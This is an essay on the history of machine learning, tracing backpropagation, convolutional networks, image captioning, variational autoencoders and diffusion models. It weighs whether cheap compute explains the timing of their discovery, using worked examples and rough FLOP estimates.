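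The resulting technical report of September 1985 mentions Parker's technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and LeCun's French paper, given at a Paris conference that June. A short version, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), appeared in *Nature* in October 1986. It acknowledges that Parker and LeCun had found variants independently.

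### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber has long argued that the field credits the wrong people. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he complained that misleading accounts were easy to find and traced the idea back to the control theorists. In his view, Linnainmaa published the algorithm and Werbos applied it to neural networks, but the researchers who published it again in the 1980s cited neither of them, even in later surveys. The *Nature* letter has only four references, of which only LeCun's describes an earlier version of the method.

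Synced (2020) quotes Hinton as saying that press reports crediting him with inventing backpropagation are "completely wrong". In a 1995 interview, Rumelhart accepted that others had found the method earlier, and said that perhaps his group should have searched the literature better. But he thought the earlier discoverers had not done anything with it, whereas his group had realised what it could do.

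James McClelland makes the same case in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024). He says others developed backpropagation at around the same time, but that Rumelhart and Hinton's demonstrations "struck a responsive chord". McClelland worked closely with Rumelhart and is hardly neutral, but the 1985 report supports him. It lists two contributions: an efficient way to compute the derivatives, and evidence that local minima are rarely a problem. The first was not new, but the second answered the objection that had put Hinton off, and nobody could have established it by algebra alone.

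Liu tries to settle the matter by distinguishing priority (being first) from paternity (being the source of later work). By these definitions, Linnainmaa has only priority and Rumelhart only paternity. Liu gives Werbos both, arguing that neural network researchers took up the method after his 1982 paper. This is hard to reconcile with Rumelhart's statement that he had no idea Werbos had worked on it. Judging by who read whom, Werbos has a weaker claim to paternity than to priority, though the engineering society IEEE gave him a pioneer award in 1995.

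Schmidhuber is right about who came first, but the 1986 letter led most researchers to use the method. His complaint about missing citations is also fair, though to a historian of repeated discoveries, a missing citation can also suggest that someone found the method independently. If Rumelhart had read Werbos and cited him, there would have been one fewer rediscovery to count.

### Steady discovery or a cluster

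Researchers found the general algorithm at irregular intervals for almost thirty years. Besides the people in the table, Griewank names a chemical engineering group that published it in 1971 and Bernt Speelpenning, who reached it in 1980 through work on compilers. He also names himself, since he rediscovered it in 1987 after a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to find a function whose derivatives could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself.

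Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. If people needed cheap compute to have the idea, discoveries should be rare at the start of this period and common at the end. Griewank's list partly fits this prediction, since he reports many developments from 1980 onwards and names four versions published between 1980 and 1984. But Linnainmaa and the chemical engineers found the method at the start of the period, when compute was expensive. Griewank also describes his list as selective, which makes it a poor basis for calculating a discovery rate. The number of people writing numerical software also grew greatly over these years, which should have produced more rediscoveries even if compute made no difference.

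For neural networks the dates are much closer together. Rumelhart found the method in 1982, and Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group all wrote it down in 1985. Werbos also published in 1982, but he had the idea by about 1971 and took more than a decade to get it into print. That leaves three discoverers who found it within a few years of each other, which may be evidence that something had brought the idea within reach in the early 1980s.

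The discovery of backpropagation could also be dated to 1967, when the Japanese mathematician Shun'ichi Amari proposed training networks with several layers by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the error. He and a student named Saito used this method on a 1960s computer to train hidden units in a five-layer network with two adjustable layers. Rumelhart was willing to count this as another discovery of backpropagation, but Schmidhuber treats it as a different and generally less efficient method.

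### Could a computer of 1970 have done it?

The networks of 1985 and 1986 were tiny. In the exclusive-or problem, a network must answer 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on, which no network without hidden units can do. In the symmetry problem, it must detect whether a row of six inputs reads the same in both directions. In the family-tree problem, it learns facts about two families with the same structure, one English and one Italian, such as who Colin's aunts are.

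The published descriptions are detailed enough to roughly estimate the compute, using about six FLOP per weight for each example, as with LeNet-5. The weights counted below include one bias for each hidden or output unit, an adjustable number the unit adds to its total.

| Network | Weights | Training | Total compute | Time at 100,000 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 7 | 558 passes through 4 examples | 94,000 FLOP | 1 second |
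| Symmetry | 17 | 1,425 passes through 64 examples | 9.3 million FLOP | 1.5 minutes |
| Family trees | 630 | 1,500 passes through 100 examples | 570 million FLOP | 1.6 hours |

These figures don't include computing the logistic function, which could double the first two. The last column uses roughly the speed of the IBM 7094, a 1962 mainframe. Linnainmaa could use one in Copenhagen for heavy jobs. The fastest computers of 1970 were far faster. The VAX-11/780, common in university departments by the early 1980s, was only about as fast as the 7094 but sold for a small fraction of the price.

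Any university with a mainframe could therefore have trained the exclusive-or network in 1970. Rumelhart regarded exclusive-or as the key problem, and Minsky and Seymour Papert had used problems of this kind in 1969 to show the limits of networks without hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network hundreds of times, and it got stuck in a local minimum only twice. Repeating all the runs in 1970 would have taken minutes.

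A lack of compute better explains why there were no larger experiments. One run of the family-tree network would have been feasible in 1970, but researchers rarely get a new method to work on the first attempt, and dozens of runs would have taken days on a shared mainframe. Werbos recalls taking computer courses partly to get computer time. NETtalk, a network from about 1986 that learned to read English text aloud, had 18,629 weights, so the 7094 would have needed about a second for each letter of training text and more than a day for 100,000 letters.

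Minsky partly supported this explanation in a 1991 interview. He said that he had known of Werbos's idea, that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it, and that he had expected it to get stuck in local minima. Werbos remembers Minsky objecting for a different reason at their meeting in the early 1970s. By his account, Minsky told him that everyone knew neurons produced only ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists.

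Compute explains even less of the delay between 1982 and 1985. At Schmidhuber's rate, compute became about four times cheaper in those three years, a small change compared with the difference between one second and 1.6 hours in the table. Rumelhart had the method the whole time. In 1983 he took slides about it to a meeting in Pittsburgh but decided at the last minute to talk about something else.

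Small computer simulations did help researchers choose between methods. Hinton said that without them he would still have believed in the Boltzmann machine, which looked beautiful on paper but turned out to be extremely slow. Terrence Sejnowski, his collaborator on that method, tried backpropagation after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983 and found it about ten times faster. This supports the claim that compute helps researchers see which ideas work, although these experiments were small enough to run on much older machines.

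### Other explanations for the cluster

A simpler explanation is that more people were looking. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years in the early 1960s trying to train networks with two adaptive layers, then gave up and moved to other work. Rumelhart became interested in neural networks after a conference in June 1979 and planned to spend five years on them, starting with six months of regular meetings with Hinton and McClelland to read everything they could find. Schmidhuber disputes the common story that neural network research died out in the 1970s, since it continued in Japan and the Soviet Union. But the revival in the United States is enough to explain why Rumelhart took up the problem when he did.

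The researchers' choice of artificial neuron probably mattered more. Widrow's units switched between two values. He later said that he had badly wanted something like backpropagation, but that nobody at the time knew it needed a smooth unit. As late as the mid-1980s, Hinton's students refused to work on the method, partly because real neurons supposedly could not send graded signals. Rumelhart and McClelland came from psychology, where they had modelled perception as a continuous process, and may have found smooth units more natural. With smooth units, backpropagation can be derived in about a page.

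The cluster of discoveries may be less impressive than it looks, because researchers could have shared ideas at meetings. Rumelhart, Hinton and Sejnowski moved in the same small circle, and people can hear about a promising method without reading a paper. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Parker or LeCun heard of Rumelhart's work this way, and Rumelhart's group described both men's work as independent. But Parker and LeCun could still have picked up the more general belief that hidden units were worth training, which is a large part of the discovery.

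The rediscoveries ended because of how the method was demonstrated in 1986. Rumelhart and colleagues printed pictures of the weights in the family-tree network, which showed that one hidden unit distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. They had not supplied any of these categories. The network also answered correctly on the four facts left out of its training. By contrast, Werbos called his thesis *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*. The pattern recognition researcher Laveen Kanal borrowed a copy in 1975, lost it under other papers, and later wondered whether a title about neural networks would have caught his attention. After the letter in *Nature*, researchers in the field could hardly miss the method, so they had no reason to discover it again.

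The 1986 letter demonstrated backpropagation only on toy problems, with modest compute even for the time. Many researchers continued to believe that networks with many layers needed a separate stage of training before backpropagation could work. Schmidhuber dates the end of this belief to 2010, when his colleague Dan Ciresan trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on GPUs and set a record for recognising handwritten digits. That was 40 years after Linnainmaa's thesis and two years before AlexNet.

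## Convolutional networks, from 1979 to 2012

AlexNet, which won the main image recognition contest of 2012, was a convolutional network. Kunihiko Fukushima had described the basic design in Japan 33 years earlier, and Yann LeCun had trained such networks by backpropagation since 1989. Hooker uses this delay as her main example of the hardware lottery, in which a method succeeds because it suits the available machines. The dates partly support her, though other things besides compute also arrived late.

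### How a convolutional layer works

In an ordinary layer of a neural network, every unit has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer instead slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and does the same calculation at each position.

Suppose an image is four pixels wide and four pixels high. The left half is dark (0) and the right half is bright (1), so every row reads 0, 0, 1, 1. The filter covers two by two pixels, and both of its rows are −1, 1. At each position, the layer multiplies the four pixels under the filter by the four weights and adds the results:

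- Over columns 1 and 2, every pixel is 0, so the sum is 0.
- Over columns 2 and 3, each row gives (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the sum is 2.
- Over columns 3 and 4, each row gives (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 0, so the sum is 0.

The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so the output is a three-by-three grid where every row is 0, 2, 0. The 2s mark the vertical edge in the middle of the image. In general, the output width is (image width − filter width) / step + 1, which here is (4 − 2) / 1 + 1 = 3.

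A real layer has many filters, and backpropagation sets their weights. Many networks then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each block of the output. If the edge in the example moves one pixel to the left, the largest number is still 2, so later layers can detect the edge without information about its exact position.

Sharing weights suits images because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. The filter above has 4 weights, while an ordinary layer with the same 16 inputs and 9 outputs would have 144. The reduction is far greater in a large network. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters with about 35,000 weights in total, and an ordinary layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 45 billion.

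The design also suits GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. A GPU can apply a filter at many positions in parallel because the result at one position doesn't depend on the result at another. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer is applied at 3,025 positions per image, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it thousands of times.

### From the neocognitron to AlexNet

Fukushima published his network, the neocognitron, in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980. Fukushima (2019) recalls in *Neocognitron* that findings about the visual systems of mammals suggested the network's structure. Layers of filters alternated with layers that shrank the image, as in later networks, but the neocognitron learned without labelled examples and did not use backpropagation. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, credits Alex Waibel with adding backpropagation and shared weights in 1987,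 for speech recognition. LeCun's team used the combination for images two years later. The layout was therefore first written up in 1979, and the version that people use now in 1987.

Neither date suggests that cheap compute produced the idea. Fukushima started from biology, and Waibel and LeCun needed backpropagation, which the 1986 letter in *Nature* had just made widely known. Waibel and LeCun may not have worked independently. Hinton co-authored Waibel's 1989 paper, and LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before joining Bell Labs in 1988, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

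LeCun's 1989 network classified handwritten digits from postal codes. It trained for three days on a Sun workstation and misclassified 5 per cent of the test digits. This was a useful result on a narrow task. For most of the next twenty years, neural networks had no clear advantage over other learning methods in image recognition, so it is hard to date the demonstration at scale to the 1990s.

Researchers began to run neural networks on graphics cards (GPUs) in the early 2000s. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) cites speed-ups of nearly 20 times in 2004 and up to 72.6 times in 2008, neither for convolutional networks. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a GPU in 2006, about four times as fast as on an ordinary processor. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) reported speed-ups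 of just over 10 times for small networks and more than 60 times for very large ones. Cireşan's team worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland and soon began to win contests with this program.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest in September 2012. Krizhevsky had trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each at launch. Training a single network took five to six days.

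The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the Toronto team had an error rate of 16.4 per cent and the runner-up 26.2 per cent. With extra training images, the team lowered its rate to 15.3 per cent. The 2011 winner's error rate had been 25.8 per cent, so the best of the other entries was no better than the winner a year earlier.

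| Network | Weights | Training images | Compute for one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 | 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

The compute figures are rough estimates, made in the same way as for LeNet-5. AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion FLOP to process one image, and training went through the 1.2 million images 90 times. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several such networks, so its total compute was several times larger.

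### Compute before 2012

Jeff Dean, later a head of research at Google, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 about training one neural network on many processors in parallel. He was convinced that networks needed only more computing power, and hoped that using 64 processors instead of one would let them solve more interesting problems. Dean now says the networks needed about a million times more computing power, and that computers that powerful began to appear in about 2008. Even if his 64 processors had worked together perfectly, he would have fallen short by a factor of about 16,000.

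Other figures support Dean's estimate. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber estimated that a desktop processor from 2011 was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from 1991, and that GPUs added another factor of 50 to 100, for a total of at least three million. If processors improved at a steady rate, they were only about 20,000 times faster in 2008 than in 1990, so Dean's date is right only if GPUs supplied the remaining factor of 50.

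Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much compute as training LeCun's 1989 network. On LeCun's workstation, AlexNet would have taken almost 60,000 years to train. Nobody could have trained it in 1990 on a reasonable budget and in a reasonable time.

Compute explains much less of the delay in the last few years before 2012. The Swiss team was already using GTX 580 cards in January 2011. It found that its program ran only two to three times faster on the previous model, the GTX 480, than on the older GTX 285. Cards from about 2009 could therefore have trained AlexNet in a few weeks, although they had less memory, so more of them would have been needed. That leaves a gap of about three years, short enough that it could be the time people took to notice what the cards could do.

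Large companies could also connect thousands of ordinary processors. At Google, Dean returned to his old plan and helped build DistBelief, which spread the training of one network over many machines. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in video frames. A year later, other researchers did the same task with four GPUs and two processor cores. Before GPUs, a large demonstration was possible in principle but would have been very expensive.

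### Karpathy's tenfold computer

Dean's account seems to contradict Karpathy, who recalled that in about 2011 he would have had no use for a computer ten times bigger. An experiment from that year suggests why his view was reasonable for someone working with data like CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny colour training images in ten categories. Cireşan and colleagues increased the number of filters per layer in their CIFAR-10 networks from 100 to 400, which made training about eight times slower. The error rate fell only from 20.3 to 19.5 per cent, and the last increase, from 300 filters to 400, brought no improvement.

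But the same team found a use for more compute a year later, when Cireşan and colleagues trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged their predictions. Averaging reduced the error rate from 17.4 per cent, the mean for the individual networks, to 11.2 per cent. Their 2011 report also described speed as a limiting factor, because researchers chose most features of a network by trial and error and each trial could take months on an ordinary processor. Karpathy's remark may therefore reflect the problems he was working on as much as the state of the field.

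Dean and Karpathy could both be right. In 1990, compute was so scarce that hardly anything else mattered. By 2011, there was enough compute for a large improvement in image recognition, but only with a data set big enough to train a large network.

### Data, software and training tricks

Fei-Fei Li began working on the idea for ImageNet, a large data set of labeled photographs, in 2006. Her team eventually collected more than 14 million photographs and paid people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them. The annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. PASCAL, until then the standard contest for finding objects in photographs, had 20 categories and fewer than 6,000 training images in its 2012 edition. In 2011, Hinton asked the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik what would convince him that neural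 networks were the future. Malik suggested PASCAL, Hinton said it was too small, and Malik then suggested ImageNet.

Data alone was not enough, since other methods won the first two ImageNet contests. Cireşan and colleagues used another large labelled collection, about a million images of handwritten Chinese characters, and reduced the error rate from 10 to 6.5 per cent. They estimated that training would have taken more than a year without GPUs. Large data sets and fast hardware were each much more useful with the other, and they became available at nearly the same time, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more.

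Suitable software was also scarce. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) wrote that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced neural network research. Nvidia's CUDA system let programmers use its graphics cards for general calculations, but researchers still had to write their own code for convolutional networks. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that earlier GPU versions had fixed the network's design to fit the hardware, and that optimising such code by hand was slow and error-prone. Their cards had a new kind of memory cache that made the work easier. The obstacle was small, because at least two people, Cireşan and Krizhevsky, overcame it within a few years.

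AlexNet also used two techniques that the Swiss networks did not. Its units passed on positive totals unchanged and replaced negative ones with zero, and it randomly switched off some units during training, a technique called dropout. Schmidhuber traces the first technique to Fukushima in 1969 and a version of the second to Stephen Hanson in 1990. He says both helped but neither was necessary for winning contests. He has a personal stake in this claim. His team did win without either technique, but on tasks with far fewer categories of photograph than ImageNet.

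In 2022 Karpathy tested how much such techniques matter. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network on a laptop, where it trained in about 90 seconds and misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. He then applied modern techniques, including dropout and slightly shifted copies of the training images, without making the network larger. Training took almost four times as long, and the errors fell to 32. With about seven times as much data but none of the new techniques, the network made 54 errors. With both the extra data and the new techniques, it made 24.

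Better techniques would therefore have helped a lot even in 1989, and LeCun had enough computing power to use them. But Karpathy also concluded that he would soon have run out of improvements without a bigger computer. The experiment used a tiny network and an easy task, so it doesn't show how AlexNet would have done without its tricks, but it does suggest that the tricks improved a method that already worked. A lack of compute probably explains most of the delay until about 2009, and the missing data set most of the rest.

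### Two teams about a year apart

The Swiss team won four contests before AlexNet appeared. Schmidhuber lists them as Chinese handwriting (May 2011), traffic signs (August 2011), image segmentation (spring 2012), and detection of dividing cells in cancer tissue (September 2012). In the traffic sign contest, the team's error rate was 0.56 per cent, about half that of human test subjects. A convolutional network from LeCun's group came second.

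This makes the date of the demonstration at scale debatable. In 2015, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the ImageNet contest of 2012. The *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* calls this misleading because of the results from 2011. The traffic sign system beat every rival and took substantial computation to train. The version that Cireşan and colleagues described in February 2012 trained for 37 hours on four GPUs, or about six GPU-days, compared with ten to twelve for one AlexNet.

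The main difference was the task. Traffic signs come in standard shapes and colours, and the dataset had only 43 types. ImageNet had 1,000 categories of ordinary objects, and many of the leading computer vision groups had already tried it. For general image recognition, 2012 is the better date, but 2011 is defensible. Epoch AI starts the deep learning era in 2010, partly because speech recognition researchers came to accept neural networks between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won.

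The two teams were only partly independent. Krizhevsky had written his own GPU program for small convolutional networks before 2011, so he did not get the approach from the Swiss contest wins. But those wins had been public for more than a year before the ImageNet contest, and the AlexNet paper described Cireşan's network as "somewhat similar". The Swiss team tested its networks on CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky had helped create as a student. Both teams also started from LeCun's design.

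The Toronto team therefore probably fails the test of independence for the contest result but passes it for the software, so the case is best described as half a multiple discovery. It is still good evidence that a large demonstration was within reach in 2011 and 2012, since a third group, LeCun's, was close behind. It is not evidence of when people had the idea, because convolutional networks already existed. Schmidhuber himself wrote in his survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), that the GPU versions were "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense".

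### Adoption within a year

The ImageNet contest gives an unusually clear date for adoption. In 2012, one of six teams used a convolutional network. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the vast majority of entries used one in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. Convolutional networks therefore passed half of entries in 2013, a year after AlexNet and 34 years after Fukushima's first paper.

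Some of this change came from newcomers. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined. Experienced teams also improved. Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0 to 15.2 per cent in one year, and Amsterdam's from 29.6 to 14.3 per cent. The switch was still incomplete. Amsterdam won the separate contest for locating objects with a system that relied on hand-designed features and used a convolutional network only to adjust its scores.

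Cheaper compute does not explain such a sudden change well, since a team could buy the same two graphics cards in 2011 as in 2013. Between those years, it gained proof that the method worked on ImageNet, along with Krizhevsky's code, which he released under a free licence. Compute had made that proof possible, and seeing it persuaded researchers to buy more GPUs.

### Four captioning systems in late 2014

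Once convolutional networks were common, researchers could use them as parts of larger systems. In late 2014, four groups published programs that described a photograph in a sentence. Three were at the University of Toronto, Google and Stanford, and the fourth was a collaboration between the Chinese company Baidu and the University of California, Los Angeles. Karpathy was an author of the Stanford paper. The four systems were very similar. In each, a convolutional network turned the photograph into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network, which handles text one word at a time, connected those numbers to a sentence.

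In an online discussion at the time, someone asked whether this was a case of multiple discovery and whether artificial general intelligence might arrive in the same way. A reply questioned how independent the papers were, since they cited much of the same work and the researchers probably shared a recent academic ancestor. The groups were closely connected. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had sold their company to Google after AlexNet, and Sutskever had just published a translation system there with Oriol Vinyals, who then led Google's captioning work.

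Discoveries can count as a multiple even when the groups cite the same earlier work. Newton and Leibniz also built on the same mathematics, and all discoverers build on something. The groups would fail the test only if one of them had known that another was building a captioning system, or that it had succeeded. Their papers came out so close together that copying a published result is unlikely, but they could have heard about each other's work through colleagues.

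The reply does more damage to what people might infer from there being four systems. If one recent paper made the next step obvious, its readers would all take that step at about the same time, and four systems would be little better evidence than two that the idea was bound to appear. The new translation systems may have had this effect. They already turned one sentence into a list of numbers and then into another sentence, so replacing the first sentence with a photograph was a fairly small change.

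The four systems are therefore good evidence that an idea can appear soon after its components become public. They only weakly support the claim that compute determined the timing, because researchers also gained better convolutional networks and the translation systems between AlexNet and the captioning papers. Any of these, or the faster GPUs of the same period, could have been the last requirement.

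## Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

Variational autoencoders and diffusion models both turn random numbers into new images. Two teams published the variational autoencoder within weeks of each other, around the start of 2014. Diffusion models appeared in 2015 but did not produce high-quality images until about 2020. If compute determines when ideas are discovered and when they are shown to work well, it should explain why the two teams published so close together and why diffusion models took about five years to produce good images.

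### How a variational autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Backpropagation adjusts both networks until the decoded image resembles the original. An autoencoder alone is a poor way to make new images, because a code picked at random may well decode to nonsense.

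A variational autoencoder solves this by blurring the codes. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the program draws the number at random from the bell curve with that mean and spread. Training then reduces the sum of two penalties. One is the difference between the image and its copy. The other, for each number in the code, is:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero for the standard bell curve (μ = 0, σ = 1) and grows as the curve departs from it. After training, the codes of real images roughly follow the standard curve, so a code drawn at random from it usually decodes to a plausible new image.

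The random draw causes a problem for training. Backpropagation needs a usable slope at every step, and a random draw has none. The reparameterisation step moves the randomness outside the network. The program draws a number ε from the standard bell curve and then computes:

z = μ + σε

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, z is 0.8. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers z by 0.004, so the slope of z is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ. The error signal can now reach the encoder as it would in any other network.

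An older estimator could also handle random draws, but it was very noisy because it used only the size of the error and not its slope. Suppose the error is z², and μ and σ are both 1. The true slope with respect to μ is 2, and both methods give 2 on average. But the older estimates have a variance of 30 and the newer ones a variance of 4, so the older method needs 7.5 times as many draws to be equally accurate. If σ is 0.1, it needs about 2,900 times as many, so the newer method's one line of algebra saves more compute than ten years of faster processors could supply.

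### Two papers a few weeks apart

Kingma and Welling published the variational autoencoder from the University of Amsterdam in December 2013, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra published it from DeepMind in London in January 2014, in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Both teams trained an encoder and a decoder together, minimised the same two loss terms, and passed gradients through the random sampling step. Their experiments had two datasets in common, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of a man's face.

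Kingma and Welling started from the reparameterisation and explained how to apply it to many kinds of random distribution. Rezende and colleagues started from two theorems about random signals, one published by Robert Price in 1958 and the other by Georges Bonnet in 1964. Using Price's theorem directly would have been too slow for long codes, so they switched to a version of z = μ + σε that handles several numbers at once. Their design also allowed several layers of random numbers, although the network they tested against rival methods on digits had only one.

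Rezende and colleagues wrote that the two approaches "were developed simultaneously", and Kingma and Welling described the DeepMind work as independent in a revised version of their paper. Both teams had an interest in saying so, but the dates support them. The papers appeared a few weeks apart, which is very little time to read a paper, build the method, test it on several data sets and write up the results. This is one of the clearest cases of simultaneous discovery in machine learning, and unlike the captioning systems of 2014, it involved the first description of a basic method.

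It is less surprising that two teams found the same solution given that several groups were working on the problem and both teams had read some of the same earlier work. Both knew the wake-sleep algorithm, which Hinton and others had used in 1995 to train an encoder and a decoder with two objectives that were not fully consistent. Both cited a 2012 paper on making the older, noisy estimator more accurate. Kingma and Welling also acknowledged that Tim Salimans and David Knowles had used a similar reparameterisation in 2013 for a different purpose.

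### Whether compute set the date

Kingma and Welling used a single ordinary processor, which they rated at 40 billion FLOP per second. Training on a million examples took 20 to 40 minutes, which implies at most 5 to 10 × 10¹³ FLOP. Their digit network had roughly 800,000 weights, so at the usual six FLOP per weight per example, training needed only about 5 × 10¹² FLOP. Overheads probably took up the rest of the time.

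A million examples is about 17 passes through the 60,000 digits. By the lower estimate, that takes twice the compute LeCun used for LeNet-5 in 1998. A run of 100 million examples would have needed about a thousandth of AlexNet's compute. Kingma and Welling found that their method learned considerably faster than wake-sleep and reached better results in every experiment, so a researcher would not have needed the longest runs to see that it worked. The DeepMind networks were similarly small, with a few hundred units in each layer.

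A laboratory could have run a convincing experiment with variational autoencoders ten years before their discovery in 2013, so scarce compute could not have directly delayed the discovery until then. Compute may have had an indirect effect, because AlexNet's success in 2012 drew people into neural networks, including some who knew the statistics that the new method required. But this explanation depends on growth in the number of researchers, and compute was only one cause of that growth.

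### How diffusion works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Most later work builds on the three-stage version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

The program first ruins images by adding a little random noise 1,000 times. It doesn't have to carry out every step, because a formula gives the result of any number of steps at once. The formula multiplies each pixel's original value by one number, then adds a random draw from the standard bell curve multiplied by a second number. The numbers below follow from the noise levels that Ho and colleagues chose.

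| Step | Original multiplied by | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

To train the network, the program picks an image, a step and some noise at random, mixes the image and noise in proportions set by the step, and has the network predict the noise from the mixture. For example, at step 250, a pixel with brightness 0.8 (on a scale from −1 to 1) and a noise draw of 0.5 give a mixture of 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.92. If the network predicts noise of 0.4, the squared error is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce it.

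To create a picture, the program starts with pure noise at step 1,000. At each step, it uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a small part of it, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, except at the last step. Large shapes appear first and fine details last. This is slow because one picture takes 1,000 passes through the network.

### From 2015 to 2021

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues first described diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They borrowed the idea from physics, where a drop of ink spreads through water in tiny steps that are each simple to describe. They already used 1,000 steps for most of their images, and released their code. Their network learned the mean and spread of each backward step instead of predicting the noise. On handwritten digits the model scored 317 bits, against 325 for a generative adversarial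 network (GAN), a rival method published by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014. A GAN trains one network to forge images and another to detect the forgeries. Researchers later came to distrust this score, but by that measure diffusion did not look far behind in 2015.

In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford trained a network to learn, at several noise levels, which small changes would make an image more likely. Their program then made those changes to generate images. They chose the settings for generating images by hand after training, so a program built from their paper would have differed noticeably from the 2015 one, and their work is at most a partial rediscovery. It scored 25.3 on CIFAR-10 by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower.

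Ho and colleagues showed in June 2020 that the two approaches were closely related, and cut the score to 3.17. This narrowly beat 3.26, the best result from a GAN without category labels, although a GAN with labels had reached 2.67. On larger pictures of churches, they scored 7.89, worse than the best GAN's 3.86. They used very little training compute for 2020, so this wasn't a demonstration at scale.

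Diffusion models were demonstrated at scale in May 2021, six years after they were first described. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI used them to generate ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide, and scored 4.59 on Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN. Their network was about 15 times as large as the diffusion network used for CIFAR-10 in 2020.

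### Testing the compute explanation

Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on a Google TPU v3-8, which they considered similar to eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. The table below compares this with what laboratories could do in 2015, assuming they had four GTX Titan X cards, which cost about $1,000 each that year, running at 40 per cent of their top speed. All the figures are rough. VGG is an image recognition network from the University of Oxford, whose creators reported training each version for two to three weeks on four slightly older cards.

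| Training run | Compute | Time on four 2015 cards |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 14 hours |
| VGG, 2014 | 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 12 days |
| Diffusion on CIFAR-10, 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4 to 5 days |
| Diffusion on bedroom pictures, 2020 | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8 to 9 months |

A university team therefore used more compute in 2014 than the CIFAR-10 result needed in 2020. The six-year gap is slightly longer than the five years allowed earlier for people to notice an opportunity. Limited compute explains the delay much better for larger images, since few laboratories in 2015 would have used a machine for most of a year on an unproven method.

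Researchers also do many more runs while developing a model than the one they publish. Ho and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures to score a model, which took about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than training AlexNet. On the 2015 machine, each test would have taken about 17 hours. This would have slowed research considerably, but a laboratory with several machines could still have done the work in a year or so.

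The team's comparison shows that changes in the method mattered more. They kept the network the same and varied what it predicted and how they scored its errors during training.

| Network predicts | Training objective | FID on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly less noisy image | Full formula, learned spread | 23.69 |
| Slightly less noisy image | Full formula, fixed spread | 13.22 |
| Noise | Full formula, fixed spread | 13.51 |
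| Noise | Plain squared error | 3.17 |

The full formula comes from probability theory and gives extra weight to images with hardly any noise. Dropping that weighting makes the network focus on harder cases, and it improved the score from 13.51 to 3.17 without a larger network. The change also made the model slightly worse at assigning high probability to real images, which was the standard test for methods of this type. Researchers who followed the theory and the standard test would therefore have avoided the change that produced good pictures.

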